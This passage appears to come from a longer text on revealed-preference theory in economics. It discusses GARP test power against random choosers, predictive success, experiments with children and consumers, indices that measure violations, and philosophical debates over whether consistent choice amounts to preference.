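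*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* traces how the interpretation of Becker's model of random behavior changed between his article and later experiments on demand. Experimenters came to use the random consumer as the alternative against which they test utility maximization. Bronars (1987) took the decisive step in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*. He simulated consumers who choose at random from the budgets that real consumers had faced, and defined the test's power as the proportion who violated GARP. Aizcorbe (1991), in *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, later gave algebraic formulas for a lower bound on this power.

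Bronars defined three versions of the random consumer. In Method 1, all points on the budget line are equally likely. Method 2 draws random budget shares that are equal on average across goods, and Method 3 centres the random shares on what people actually bought. Andreoni and colleagues applied all three to two laboratory experiments. In one, participants divided money between themselves and another person on eight budgets. In the other, they faced more budgets and chose gambles, giving up some chance of winning for a larger prize. The table shows how many choosers violated GARP at least once.

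| Choosers | Sharing money | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Random, Method 1 | 75% | 91% |
| Random, Method 2 | 59% | 80% |
| Random, Method 3 | 44% | 86% |
| Actual participants | 9% | 44% |

The participants did much better than random choosers in both experiments, but how strongly a pass suggests that someone is a maximizer depends heavily on how the random chooser is defined. Under Method 1, a random chooser passes the test for sharing money 25% of the time and the test for gambles 9% of the time. A maximizer always passes, and so is four times as likely as a random chooser to pass the first test and eleven times as likely to pass the second. Under Method 3, a random chooser passes the sharing test more than half the time, so a maximizer is less than twice as likely to pass it.

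### Predictive success

A high pass rate in a group of people could mean that the theory describes them well or that the test is easy. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, put the choice as one between a triumph for economic theory and a warning that "almost anything goes". To tell the two apart, they used a measure that the economist Reinhard Selten had proposed in 1991 for theories that predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one. Such a theory does well if many observations fall inside the range and the range is small. Selten's measure, *predictive success*, is the difference between the two:

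predictive success = pass rate − share of all possible outcomes that would pass

For GARP, the possible outcomes are all the ways of spending the whole budget on every occasion. The share of them that would pass is the random benchmark under Method 1. Crawford and De Rock (2013) note that Selten derived the subtraction from a set of axioms, and that other axioms would give different formulas.

The score can range from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that nearly everyone passes a test that random choosers nearly always fail. A value near 0 means that people pass about as often as random choosers would. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain, a value near −1 means that the people observed fail a test that almost any behaviour would pass. In the experiments above, predictive success is 0.91 − 0.25 = 0.66 for sharing money and 0.56 − 0.09 = 0.47 for gambles. The score is lower for gambles because,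 although that test was harder to pass by chance, the share of people who passed it was much smaller.

Beatty and Crawford applied the measure to a large, nationally representative survey of Spanish consumers and concluded that it can radically change how well economic theory appears to perform. *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) reports results for 671 households from Spanish survey data, with each household's purchases in 14 categories of goods observed over eight successive quarters. Predictive success for GARP was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.008 to 0.033, which includes zero. These results imply that about 92% of the households passed, and that about 91% of random choosers would have passed on the same budgets. Without that comparison, the households' pass rate would look like strong confirmation of utility maximization.

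A score near zero can also occur because hardly anyone satisfies the theory. Demuynck tested the same households against the *life-cycle model*, in which a household plans its spending over time to maximize a discounted sum of each period's utility. The model scored 0.001, and the figures imply that only one household out of 671 passed. The test was so strict that hardly any random chooser would have passed either. Predictive success doesn't distinguish a test that is too easy to fail from a theory that hardly anyone satisfies, so researchers also need to report the pass rate and the benchmark.

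It also evaluates a theory for a population, not for a single worm or chatbot. If one chooser passes, the benchmark alone determines how much the pass counts against random choice. Other choosers' pass rate matters only as background information about how common maximizers are.

### A test that children can fail

An experiment with children shows what a test looks like when participants could realistically fail it. *GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) studied 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates (about 21 on average). The goods were small bags of potato chips and boxes of fruit juice. Each participant got 11 pages, each listing three to seven combinations of the goods on a budget line, and circled their favorite on each page. They could revise their choices twice. At the end, they took home their choice from one page the experimenters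 picked, so any choice could count.

Chips and juice came only in whole units, which can make the ordinary version of GARP wrongly reject a maximizer. To avoid this, Harbaugh and colleagues counted a chosen bundle as strictly preferred to a second bundle only if the page offered an option with at least as much of both goods as the second bundle and more of one. They simulated 10,000 random choosers of two kinds. One kind chose every combination on a page with equal probability, and the other chose each combination as often as the participants had.

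| Group | Share with no violations | Average number of violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Random, weighted by actual choices | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |

A violation here is a choice that contradicts at least one other, so the maximum is 11. The choosers who gave every combination the same probability did slightly worse, with 8.9 violations and an index of 0.65. A random chooser passes about one time in fifty, so a 7-year-old with no violations is very unlikely to have circled bundles at random. Consistency improved between ages 7 and 11 but hardly at all after that.

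Harbaugh and colleagues say their data do not support the conclusion that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally. A pass rate depends on the budgets as well as the people choosing, so participants who passed this 11-page test might have failed a harder one. A harder test might also have separated the 11-year-olds from the undergraduates, whose pass rates were nearly equal.

### More goods make the test easier

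A shopper choosing at random among twenty goods is usually less likely to fail the test than one choosing at random between two. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that for a fixed number of purchases the random benchmark approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. They assume that relative prices differ across goods and continue to do so as goods are added, without becoming extreme.

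Extending the two-budget example shows why. Suppose half of the goods cost $2 and half cost $1 on the first occasion, the prices swap on the second, and the budget is $10 both times. A chooser spends a share s of the first budget on the $2 goods. At the new prices, those goods cost half as much and the rest cost twice as much, so the whole bundle costs 10 × (2 − 1.5s) dollars. It is affordable only if s is at least two thirds. A violation therefore requires the chooser to spend at least two thirds of the money on the more expensive half of the goods on both occasions.

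With two goods, a random chooser does this on a single occasion with probability 1/3. With four goods, the probability falls to 7/27, because the chooser must put most of the money on two particular goods, and most ways of splitting it among four goods are more even than that. With many goods, a lopsided split is about as rare as a very lopsided run of coin tosses.

| Number of goods | Probability of spending two thirds or more on the expensive half, on one occasion | Random benchmark for two budgets |
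|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 26% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 14% | 97.9% |
| 20 | 6% | 99.6% |

Crawford and Tian's proof also covers longer cycles. In every cycle, at least one step requires a bundle to be affordable at prices that are higher on average, relative to the budget, than those the chooser paid for it. This is possible only if the chooser concentrated spending on the goods that were cheap at those higher prices, which someone choosing at random among many goods rarely does.

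More purchases make the test easier to fail, but only slowly. Crawford and Tian ran simulations in which prices varied as much as they do in scanner data on the grocery shopping of 2,100 Denver households. With 10 purchases, the random benchmark exceeds 90% once there are 9 goods. With 20 purchases, it takes 13 goods to exceed 90%, and even with 50 purchases, the benchmark reaches 95% by 20 goods. This explains why the test was so hard to fail for the Spanish households, whose data covered 14 categories and eight quarters.

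Choosing budgets carefully also slows the loss of power. Many laboratory experiments draw budget lines at random from a limited range and discard those that are too close to the origin to cross many others. With 25 such budgets and 20 goods, 60% of random choosers would pass, compared with 99% with the scanner-data prices. A more elaborate design picks each new budget so that the chooser can just afford their previous bundle. But in the simulations, this design made the test easier to pass than ordinary random budgets did, because one extreme set of prices can push the next budget line so far in or out that the lines hardly cross.

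Researchers can also test a stronger hypothesis. If a shopper's ranking of foods doesn't depend on what clothes they have, and vice versa, their choices must satisfy GARP within each group of goods as well as overall. For 24 goods and 10 purchases, the random benchmark is 99.96%. Dividing the goods into six groups of four and imposing the extra conditions reduces it to at most 7%. However, a shopper whose overall ranking is perfectly stable may fail this stricter test if their ranking of foods depends on what clothes they have.

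Using two goods, as in the worm and GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments, is therefore a sensible way to test an unfamiliar kind of chooser.

### How many choices a pass needs

Even with few goods, someone who passes on ten purchases might have failed on the eleventh. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases a researcher needs before a pass rules out a given size of departure from utility maximization. In their setup, the chooser follows a fixed rule that assigns a bundle to every combination of prices and income, and only the budgets are drawn at random. They measure the departure, ε, as the average distance between the bundles the rule picks and those the closest utility maximizer would pick.

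The argument needs one further assumption, that purchases change only gradually as prices and income change, with a known limit L on how fast. With enough observations, any gradual rule that fits all of them must be within ε of the chooser's true rule, including on budgets the researcher never offered. So if the true rule is more than ε from every utility maximizer, no utility maximizer can fit the observations, and by Afriat's theorem the choices must violate GARP. The probability that such a chooser's choices satisfy GARP anyway is at most δ, a small number the researcher can set in advance.

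The number of purchases that is sufficient for this grows, with ℓ goods, in proportion to

(1/ε²) × [ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ)]

Halving the departure to be ruled out multiplies the formula's main term by more than 2^(ℓ+3), which is 32 for two goods and 128 for four. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra purchases, because δ enters only through a logarithm, but greater precision requires many more. The formula gives a number of purchases that is always enough, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

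Gauthier and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many purchases GARP needs to detect 90% of consumers who depart from utility maximization. They started with consumers who maximize utility over four goods, then altered their demand in a way that no utility function can account for, by 0.02 to 0.25 on a standardized scale. The line they fitted to the results implies about 84 purchases for the smallest alteration and about 27 for the largest. Testing whether choices under risk maximize *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, would take about 19 purchases for the smallest alteration. Expected utility is a much narrower hypothesis, so a small departure is easier to detect.

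These figures favour the test because prices varied more in the simulation than they usually do in real data. Gauthier and colleagues say their theorems mainly show what finite data can establish in principle, because researchers seldom know how fast a chooser's purchases can change. Still, the simulations suggest that a few dozen choices can expose a chooser who is far from maximizing anything, but may miss one who is nearly consistent.

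### Whether random choice is the right comparison

The power of a test depends on which alternative to rational choice one picks, and Crawford and De Rock write that there are "many alternatives to rational choice models but no obvious benchmark". Random choice is one alternative, though people who lack stable preferences presumably don't shop that way. On the three budgets above, 13 in 45 random choosers fail. Suppose instead that a chooser picks at random but never buys more than 3 of whichever fruit costs $2. The first and second purchases are then each unaffordable on both of the other occasions, so this chooser always passes, and the test has no power against them.

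One response is to simulate consumers who allocate only a fraction of their spending at random, as Hjertstrand (2021) does in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*. Varying the fraction gives a curve of power values, which shows how erratic a consumer must be before the test is likely to detect it.

Another way is to generate random choosers from real people's choices. Suppose Ann buys (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (6, 2) at prices (1, 2), while Ben buys (2, 6) and (2, 4) at the same prices. Both satisfy GARP. Andreoni and colleagues would pool the two purchases made on each budget and draw one from each pool to form an artificial participant. One of the four combinations, Ann's first purchase with Ben's second, violates GARP, so the power is 25%, compared with 11% for uniform random choice. If Ann and Ben had both bought mostly the cheaper fruit, no combination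 would have violated GARP and the power would have been zero. This method, a form of *bootstrapping*, measures whether the budget lines cross where people actually choose. The 2% benchmark in the experiment with children comes from this method.

But bootstrapping can exaggerate power. If Ann likes apples and Ben likes oranges, it can create an artificial participant who chooses like Ann on one budget and Ben on the next, which a real person is unlikely to do. Andreoni and colleagues also propose a weighted version, which draws an artificial participant's next choice mostly from people whose other choices were similar. Its result depends on how similar they have to be. If the standard is too strict, each artificial participant is nearly a copy of a real one, and the method only measures how often the real participants failed.

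The *Afriat power index*, also from Andreoni and colleagues, needs no simulated choosers. It measures how much a researcher would have to change the budgets of someone who passed before the same choices violated GARP. For the purchases (2, 6), (6, 2) and (3, 3), the budgets would have to be a third larger. The $6 budget would then be $8, and the chooser who took (3, 3) could have afforded (2, 6) or (6, 2). A small figure means that the choices came close to violating GARP, and a large one means that the test was not sensitive to them. A third is a large figure, which agrees with the 71% benchmark.

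Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, keep random behaviour as the comparison but reverse the burden of proof. An ordinary GARP test treats the chooser as a utility maximizer unless the data contain a violation, so a weak test favours the theory. Cherchye and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the consumer behaves randomly, which they represent by permuting the data. They accept that the consumer approximately maximizes utility only if the evidence is strong enough to reject random behaviour. Under this rule, budgets that never cross would support no conclusion about the shopper.

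All these methods measure how well a test detects choosers who can violate GARP, but they can't detect a chooser who follows a rule that never violates it. Harbaugh and colleagues first tried economics graduate students and faculty as the adults to compare with the children. Most chose only chips or only juice from each page, and explained afterwards that they knew this would guarantee consistency. They cared mainly about avoiding embarrassing violations, and only secondarily about getting the snacks they preferred. Harbaugh and colleagues replaced them with undergraduates who had not yet studied revealed preference. More budgets or crossings would not have exposed the economists' strategy, because a utility function that values only chips, or only the total number of items, fits it perfectly.

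## What failing a test shows

Most people fail a demanding test of revealed-preference axioms. In an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, 154 people each made 50 investment choices, dividing a fixed budget among three assets at varying prices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) found in *GARP-EFM* that only 20 of them satisfied GARP. This does not show that the other 134 had no preferences about money.

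GARP can help predict the choices of people who violate it. Aguiar and Kashaev gave Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model from Amazon, each person's first 35 choices and had it predict the rest. After they trained the model further on artificial choosers who all satisfied GARP, its error in predicting the real people fell by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 or 15. GARP may not explain all of the improvement, because the artificial data could also teach the model things that hold for random choosers, such as that a higher price makes an asset less affordable.

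### Measuring the size of a failure

A chooser fails GARP whether the data contain one contradiction worth a few cents or many large ones. Economists therefore also measure how far a chooser is from passing, usually with the efficiency index, which Afriat proposed in the early 1970s. For any number e between 0 and 1, the purchase xₜ counts as revealed preferred to y only if y cost at most the fraction e of what the chooser spent, so that pₜ·y ≤ e × pₜ·xₜ. At e = 1 this is the ordinary definition. As e falls, fewer bundles count as affordable and contradictions disappear. The efficiency index is the highest e at which none remain.

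This is why the index was 0.8 for the chooser who took (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 4) at prices (1, 2). Each time, the chooser spent $10 when the other bundle would have cost $8. If e is 0.9, each budget shrinks to $9, which is still more than $8, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8, each budget shrinks to exactly $8, so each bundle is revealed to be only at least as good as the other, which GARP allows.

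Researchers often say such a chooser wastes 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that money is wasted only if the chooser could have reached the same goal for less. The goal can't be utility, he argues, since no utility function fits the choices of someone who violates GARP.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more carefully, as a measure of overspending. For any increasing, continuous utility function, they ask how much less the chooser could have spent on each occasion while reaching the same utility. With the function min(2a + b, a + 2b), both purchases score 8, which the chooser could have reached for $8 each time, so they overspent by 20% twice. With the function 2a + b, the first purchase was the best available, so the chooser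 didn't overspend. The second scored only 8, which 4 apples would have provided for $4, so they overspent by 60%. Under any such function, the chooser overspent by at least 20% on at least one occasion, and the first function shows that they need not have overspent by more than that on either. Echenique accepts this wording, but points out that it doesn't mean the chooser wastes a fifth of their income overall.

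Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, measure failures by how much a clever trader could earn from them. On the first occasion, the trader sells our chooser (4, 2) for $10 and buys (2, 4) on the market for $8. On the second, the trader sells (2, 4) for $10 and replaces the (4, 2) for $8. The trader ends with the same fruit and $4 more. The *money pump index* is this profit as a share of what the chooser spent:

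money pump index = Σ pₖ·(xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ·xₖ

The sums run over the purchases in the cycle, with the first purchase following the last. Here the index is 4/20 = 0.2.

The two measures can disagree. In an example from Echenique, scaled up to $10 budgets, a consumer buys (4, 8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (10, 0) at prices (1, 0.5). The second bundle would have cost $5 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost $8 at the second prices. The efficiency index is again 0.8, because shrinking the budgets by a fifth removes one of the two comparisons, which is enough to break the cycle. The money pump index adds both differences and divides by total spending, which gives 7/20 = 0.35.

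Echenique and colleagues applied their index to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 American households, 396 of which violated GARP. The typical violation was worth about 6% of a household's food spending, or $12.80 a month. Shelf prices often differ from what customers pay. The researchers could not reject the hypothesis that every household was maximizing utility and that errors in the recorded prices caused the violations. However, their test tends to accept this hypothesis too often.

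A trader can also make money from someone who satisfies GARP. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality*, imagine a consumer who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). The trader loses $2 on the first occasion and gains $4 on the second. The consumer may still have a good reason for these purchases, since the goods might be festive foods, which people buy more of during the holidays even though they cost more. GARP rules out only pumps in which the trader gains on some occasion and loses on none.

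Different kinds of inconsistency can also produce the same score. Echenique compares two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have a "Jekyll" self and a "Hyde" self with opposite tastes. Suppose each has $30 on ten occasions, and the prices of apples and oranges alternate between ($1, $3) and ($1.50, $1.50). Hyde always spends 90% of the money on oranges, and Jekyll spends 90% on apples. Alice is Hyde nine times out of ten, while Bob switches every time. At the equal prices, Jekyll buys 18 apples and 2 oranges, which would have cost $24 at the unequal prices, so both shoppers get an efficiency index of 0.8. But the *Houtman–Maks index*, the largest share of choices that are consistent with each other, is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.

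No particular score separates maximizers from non-maximizers. Varian suggested 0.95 as a cutoff, but only for "sentimental reasons", because statisticians are used to that number. The 154 investors averaged 0.87. Scores also depend on the budgets on offer, and Aguiar and Kashaev cite 2022 work by Nitsch and colleagues showing that the scores are very sensitive to the design of the experiment.

### Why choosers fail

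Six quite different choosers could have made the two purchases that violated GARP.

| Cause | Someone who would buy (4, 2) and then (2, 4) | What would give it away |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | Meant to take (3, 4) the first time, but moved the cursor one apple too far | Offered the same budget again, they usually take (3, 4) |
| Changed tastes | Spent 80% of the money on apples, then went off apples and spent 80% on oranges | The choices before the change satisfy GARP, and so do those after it |
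| Satiation | Wants no fruit but has to spend the $10, and takes the bundle closest to nothing on the graph | They leave money unspent when the rules allow it |
| Options the chooser sees differently | Likes apples better, but the apples were bruised on the second occasion | The contradiction disappears when the records separate bruised apples from sound ones |
| Several rankings | A couple take turns to shop, and one loves apples while the other loves oranges | The choices sort into two consistent lists, one for each shopper |
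| No ranking | Always buys twice as many of whichever fruit costs more | They do the same with any other pair of goods |

Only the last of these choosers lacks a ranking of the bundles. A failed test is therefore weak evidence about whether the chooser has preferences until someone has looked for the cause.

Some of the noise in people's choices seems to arise before any slip, while they are working out what the options are worth. Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, scanned the brains of 33 people who made 108 choices each. For each choice, they used a trackball to pick a point on a budget line, which set how much they would win on each side of a fair coin toss. None of the 33 satisfied GARP, but the median person had 59 violations and an efficiency index of about 0.96, compared with about 4,570 violations and 0.48 for simulated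 random choosers.

To study brain activity during inconsistent choices, the researchers scored each trial. They found the utility function, from a standard family, that best fit all of a person's choices and measured the remaining misfit. They then measured the misfit again with one trial left out, and the difference was that trial's score. On trials with higher scores, the scanner picked up a stronger signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the posterior cingulate. The signal in these regions also rose with the estimated value of the gamble the person chose. The primary visual cortex, a comparison region, showed no link with inconsistency.

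Kurtz-David and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain values each option at a steady amount plus a random fluctuation, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. A person can choose a worse option only if its fluctuation is unusually large, so the signal should be stronger on inconsistent trials, which is what they found. The researchers also tested how accurately people could move the trackball to a marked target and to given coordinates. Less accurate people were not significantly less consistent in their choices, so clumsy movements and misread numbers are unlikely to explain the inconsistency.

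The result depends on the family of utility functions that the researchers assumed. When they scored trials by counting GARP violations instead, they found no significant link with brain activity, perhaps because nearly three quarters of the trials then scored zero. Their model also rests on the assumption that a steady value underlies a person's fluctuating valuations. The scans are consistent with the person having one preference that they sometimes fail to act on, but also with their having slightly different preferences from one moment to the next.

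If noisy valuation were a general trait, people who are inconsistent in one setting should be inconsistent in others. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. The researchers had two years of data on each customer's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables, and asked the same people to make 22 choices between gambles. The average efficiency index was nearly the same in both settings, 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment. But people who scored high in one setting were no more likely to score high in the other, and the same was true for the money pump index and two other measures.

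Scores agreed better between experimental tasks. Another 302 customers chose gambles, shared money with a stranger and bought ham and tomatoes on a fixed budget. The rank correlations (1 is perfect agreement) were 0.41 between gambles and sharing, 0.31 between gambles and food, and 0.25 between sharing and food. Within the supermarket, the same shoppers' scores in different years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. Scores that unstable could hardly correlate with anything else, so their lack of agreement with the experimental scores is weak evidence that the supermarket and the experiment call on different abilities. Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may be a set of several skills. Whether the scores are unstable or the tasks call on different skills, one low score doesn't show that a person is inconsistent in general.

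The supermarket data also contain signs of changing tastes. Chen and colleagues split each shopper's records by season and compared the result with random splits of the same size. If one ranking lay behind all the purchases, separating the seasons should raise consistency no more than a random split does. When spring and autumn were separated, the less consistent half scored 0.012 higher than the two seasons combined, compared with 0.009 for random splits. The difference is small but statistically significant. In spring, people shifted from meat towards vegetables. Chen and colleagues suggest that vegetables may be fresher then, or that people resolve to eat better after the Chinese New Year. The first explanation involves a change in the options rather than in tastes, and the purchase records can't distinguish it from the second.

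### Declining the last apple

Whether two choices conflict depends on which options count as the same. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1993) therefore calls the idea that choices can be consistent or inconsistent in themselves "essentially confused". He argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

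In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. If we record only what the guest takes, the guest picks nothing over an apple when those are the only options, and picks that apple over nothing when there is a second apple. No ranking of the three options fits both choices. But the guest wants an apple and doesn't want to take the last one.

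The options on offer can also change what the chooser believes. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Prices can have the same effect. The shopper who always buys twice as many of the more expensive fruit may be treating a high price as a sign of freshness. If so, the shopper does have a ranking, despite the violation.

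Sen's argument also applies when an agent passes a test. Suppose a guest who believes in leaving the last apple absent-mindedly takes it. If the guest also takes an apple from a fuller basket, the two choices are formally consistent, even though taking the last apple went against the guest's own values.

A violation of GARP shows that the chooser does not have a single, stable ranking of the options, as the researcher described them, in which more is better. It doesn't show which of these assumptions is false, and the researcher's description of the options is often the easiest one to give up.

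### Redescribing the options, and where to stop

The natural reply to Sen is that the researcher described the apples badly, because "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" are different options. A guest who ranks an apple with another left first, nothing second and the last apple third would make the choices in the example.

This reply works for any choices at all. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) gives the general method. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". A ranking with the first of these on top, then B, then C, then the second fits every choice. With purchases, we can just add the date. If Monday's apples and Tuesday's apples are different goods, each day's shopping has to be tested separately, and a single day's shopping cannot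 fail. The philosopher John Broome, who raised the problem in 1991, saw that if outcomes can be redescribed without limit, the demand for consistency rules nothing out.

Explaining away failures with less extreme redescriptions also weakens the evidence that a pass provides. Each new distinction adds goods, and more goods usually make the test easier to pass by chance.

Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but would choose mountaineering over staying at home. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If it is reasonable to care about cowardice, then staying at home instead of visiting Rome and staying at home instead of mountaineering are different outcomes, and Maurice's preferences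 fit a ranking. Filipović contrasts him with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. For Herb, Fiat shares are the same outcome whether the alternative is Renault or Volkswagen, so his preferences remain inconsistent.

Applying this limit means deciding which differences it is rational to care about. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that a preference can be irrational only in combination with others, and they would have to give up that view to accept the limit. Filipović adds that Broome's rule does not help in hard cases. Suppose Maurice would feel silly staying home to watch a documentary about mountains after turning down a mountain trip. Whether feeling silly makes staying home a different outcome depends on whether it is rational to care about feeling silly, which the rule was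 supposed to settle.

The philosopher James Dreier would instead consult Maurice's own further preferences, such as whether he prefers staying-at-home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. Nobody could offer Maurice that choice, because the alternative to staying at home would then be mountaineering, not Rome. So Dreier's limit doesn't help an observer who sees only choices. Filipović thinks all such limits fail, and suggests leaving the descriptions coarse and accepting that requirements like transitivity hold only in some domains. They might apply to investors but not to dinner guests.

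Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, leave the options as they are and list which ones a norm forbids on each menu. The chosen option then has to rank at least as high as every *permitted* option on the menu. Under the norm against taking the last apple, a guest offered one apple is permitted only to take nothing, so taking nothing reveals no preference. When there are two apples, taking one reveals that the guest ranks it at least as high as taking nothing, which no longer conflicts with the first choice.

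Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on the list, which brings the problem back. A norm that forbids everything except what the chooser took would make any choices consistent. They say they don't regard every system of norms as desirable, but their theorems don't distinguish a real norm from one invented to fit the data. A norm stated in advance does limit which choices count as consistent. In 1996, Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner worked out what choices look like under the rule of never taking the uniquely best item. As Bossert and Suzumura point out, this rule makes sense for slices of cake but not for a basket with one apple and one orange, where a guest who prefers apples has no reason to think that everyone else does.

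The random splits that Chen and colleagues used suggest a limit on finer descriptions that doesn't require a theory of which differences matter. A finer description will often remove some violations, so it should have to remove more than an arbitrary description with the same number of distinctions. Separating spring purchases from autumn ones removed more violations than random splits did, but for summer and autumn the difference was not statistically significant. This check requires many choices by the same chooser, so it couldn't settle the case of a guest who has been to dinner twice.

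## Whether consistent choice amounts to preference

Even if a single chooser has passed a demanding test and nobody disputes how the researcher described the options, the argument from consistent choices still needs its last premise, that such a regularity in choice is a preference ordering or is best explained by one. Philosophers and economists disagree about that premise because they disagree about what a preference is. Four choosers who pass the test show where their accounts of preference differ.

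### Four choosers who pass

A shopper uses two vending machines that sell fruit by weight, one with apples and the other with oranges. The shopper puts half of the day's money into each machine, whatever the prices. With $10, this buys 2.5 apples and 5 oranges when apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and 5 apples and 2.5 oranges when the prices are reversed. The shopper can do this without knowing the prices or what the machines contain.

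This shopper will satisfy GARP on any number of budgets, because spending fixed shares maximizes a utility function. Let α be the share that goes on apples, m the budget, and p and q the prices of apples and oranges. The function is a^α × b^(1−α) for a apples and b oranges, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. Someone who spends a share s on apples gets sm/p apples and (1 − s)m/q oranges, so their utility is

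U = [(m/p)^α × (m/q)^(1−α)] × [s^α × (1 − s)^(1−α)]

The chooser controls only the second bracket, which contains no prices. The slope of its logarithm is α/s − (1 − α)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below α and negative when s is above it. So the best share is α at every price.

A computer program can pass without even a fixed rule for dividing the money. Aguiar and Kashaev needed consistent purchase histories to train their forecasting model, so they wrote a generator that takes each budget in turn and splits it among three assets at random. If the purchase leaves the record consistent with GARP, the generator keeps it, and otherwise it draws again. An acceptable purchase always exists. By Afriat's theorem, some utility function fits the record so far, and the best bundle for that function on the new budget can't contradict it. (The generator can still fail if it uses up its allowance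 of draws, in which case it keeps the last one.)

With two fruits, the generator might first buy 4.5 apples and 1 orange for $10 at prices (2, 1). That bundle would cost $6.50 at prices (1, 2), so whatever the generator buys there with $10 is strictly revealed preferred to it. To avoid a contradiction, the new bundle must be one the generator couldn't have afforded the first time, which rules out the third of the new budget line with 3⅓ or more oranges. If the generator had first bought 2 apples and 6 oranges, it could have chosen any bundle on the second budget line. A second run on the same budgets would almost certainly produce different purchases, which would fit a different ranking. Aguiar and Kashaev describe the histories as coming from "utility-maximizing agents", which is correct in Afriat's sense, although nothing in the generator ranks one bundle above another.

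The third chooser, described by Rubinstein and Salant (2008) in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, knows what makes them happy but always chooses the option that makes them least happy. The cause might be a mental problem, a mistake in the person's "operating system", or a rule of thumb unrelated to their desires. Their choices from any menu fit a ranking, but it is the reverse of their own.

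Budgets complicate this example because GARP also assumes that more is better. If the goods are whisky and cigarettes, and more of either makes the person more miserable, then their choices satisfy GARP, with misery as the utility function. If the person enjoys the goods, their choices may violate it. Suppose their happiness is 2a + b, where a is the number of apples and b the number of oranges, and they must spend their whole budget. To minimize their happiness, they would buy 3 apples with $9 when apples cost $3 and oranges cost $1, and 6 oranges with $6 when both cost $1. These choices violate GARP because each time the other bundle would have cost less.

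The fourth example is an experiment on moral judgment, reported in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022). The experiment asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that one country is certain to win. That country could end the war sooner by bombing civilians, which would save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, killing 4 million civilians would save 6 million soldiers, and killing fewer would save proportionally fewer. Civilians spared and soldiers saved are then like two goods, and the rate of exchange between them is like a price. Participants chose the option they felt was morally right in 21 scenarios that varied the number of soldiers at risk and the rate. Each participant did this for two versions of the story. In one, neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war, and in the other,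 either the civilians or the soldiers had.

| Version of the story | Participants with no GARP violation | Weight on civilians (0.5 = same as soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither group willing | 71% | 0.61 |
| Civilians supported the war | 77% | 0.49 |
| Soldiers volunteered | 78% | 0.80 |

Only about 1% of simulated random responders had no violations. The weights come from a utility function that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers. They call it a "rightness function" because it ranks outcomes by how right they feel. They say such judgments influence what people do but don't determine it.

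Guzmán and colleagues argue that no inflexible rule could produce consistent compromises, meaning answers that spare some civilians and save some soldiers. But the fixed-share rule could if the options were fine enough, since a participant who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would satisfy GARP. The better evidence against such a rule is that participants, on average, saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Guzmán and colleagues also argue that nobody could have stayed consistent by checking each answer against earlier ones, since that could mean tracking 435 comparisons. This is convincing for people, but Aguiar and Kashaev's generator can easily do this kind of checking.

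### Preference as a pattern in choices

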